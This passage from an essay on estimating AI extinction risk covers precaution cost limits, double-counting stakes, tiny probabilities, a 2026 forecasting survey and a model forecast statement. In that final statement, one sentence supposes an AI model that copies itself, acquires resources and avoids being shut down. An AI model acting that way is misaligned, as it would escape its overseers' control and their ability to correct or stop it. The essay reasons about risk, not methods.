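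The rule holds only if the precaution always works. If it would prevent only a tenth of catastrophes, a credence of 1.7% justifies spending at most 0.17% of the loss. That limit also has to cover any harm the precaution does, such as delaying new medicines or giving a few companies or governments too much power.

High stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worth taking, but they don't make the catastrophe more likely. A house is no more likely to burn down because it is expensive, though its owner has more reason to insure it. Someone might think the risk is 1% but say 10% "because it's extinction we're talking about". If they then argue for strict laws because extinction would be so terrible, they have counted the stakes twice. A sceptic makes a similar mistake by lowering their estimate because they dislike the regulations a higher one might justify.

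The rule is also unreliable when a very small probability is paired with an enormous loss. If the loss is large enough, following the rule would mean taking almost any precaution against almost any threat, however far-fetched. Evidence about the size of the probability then matters most, and a guess of 0.0001% isn't a good enough reason to spend a fortune.

For a particular policy, the probability of a smaller disaster may matter more than the probability of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. That risk alone might justify many safety tests and reporting rules.

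### A statement from a careful reader

A reader who wants to be held to an opinion should say what it is about, where the numbers come from, what the best point on the other side is, and what would change her mind. This applies to dismissal as much as to concern. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should add that this means giving the worried group about 2% of the weight by the arithmetic rule, or 27% by the geometric one, and explain why. A reader who ends up somewhere in the middle might write:

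> I think there is between a 2% and a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. If I have to give one number, I say 5%. The range comes from two groups who studied the question for eight weeks in 2023 and ended up at 20% and 0.12%. The plain average is 10%, averaging the odds gives about 2%, and I don't know which method is better. I have read the main arguments on both sides, but they have hardly changed my number because I can't check what sort of goals training gives an AI system. The best argument against my estimate is that nothing like this has ever happened, and careful forecasters who spent about 80 hours on the arguments still thought the chance was close to one in a thousand. I think there is a one in five chance that, before 2030, testers will find an AI model that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they do, I'll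 go up to about 12%. If they don't, I'll go down to about 3%. I support compulsory safety tests, and would still support them if I thought the risk was 1%. I haven't decided whether to support stopping AI development, which would cost far more.
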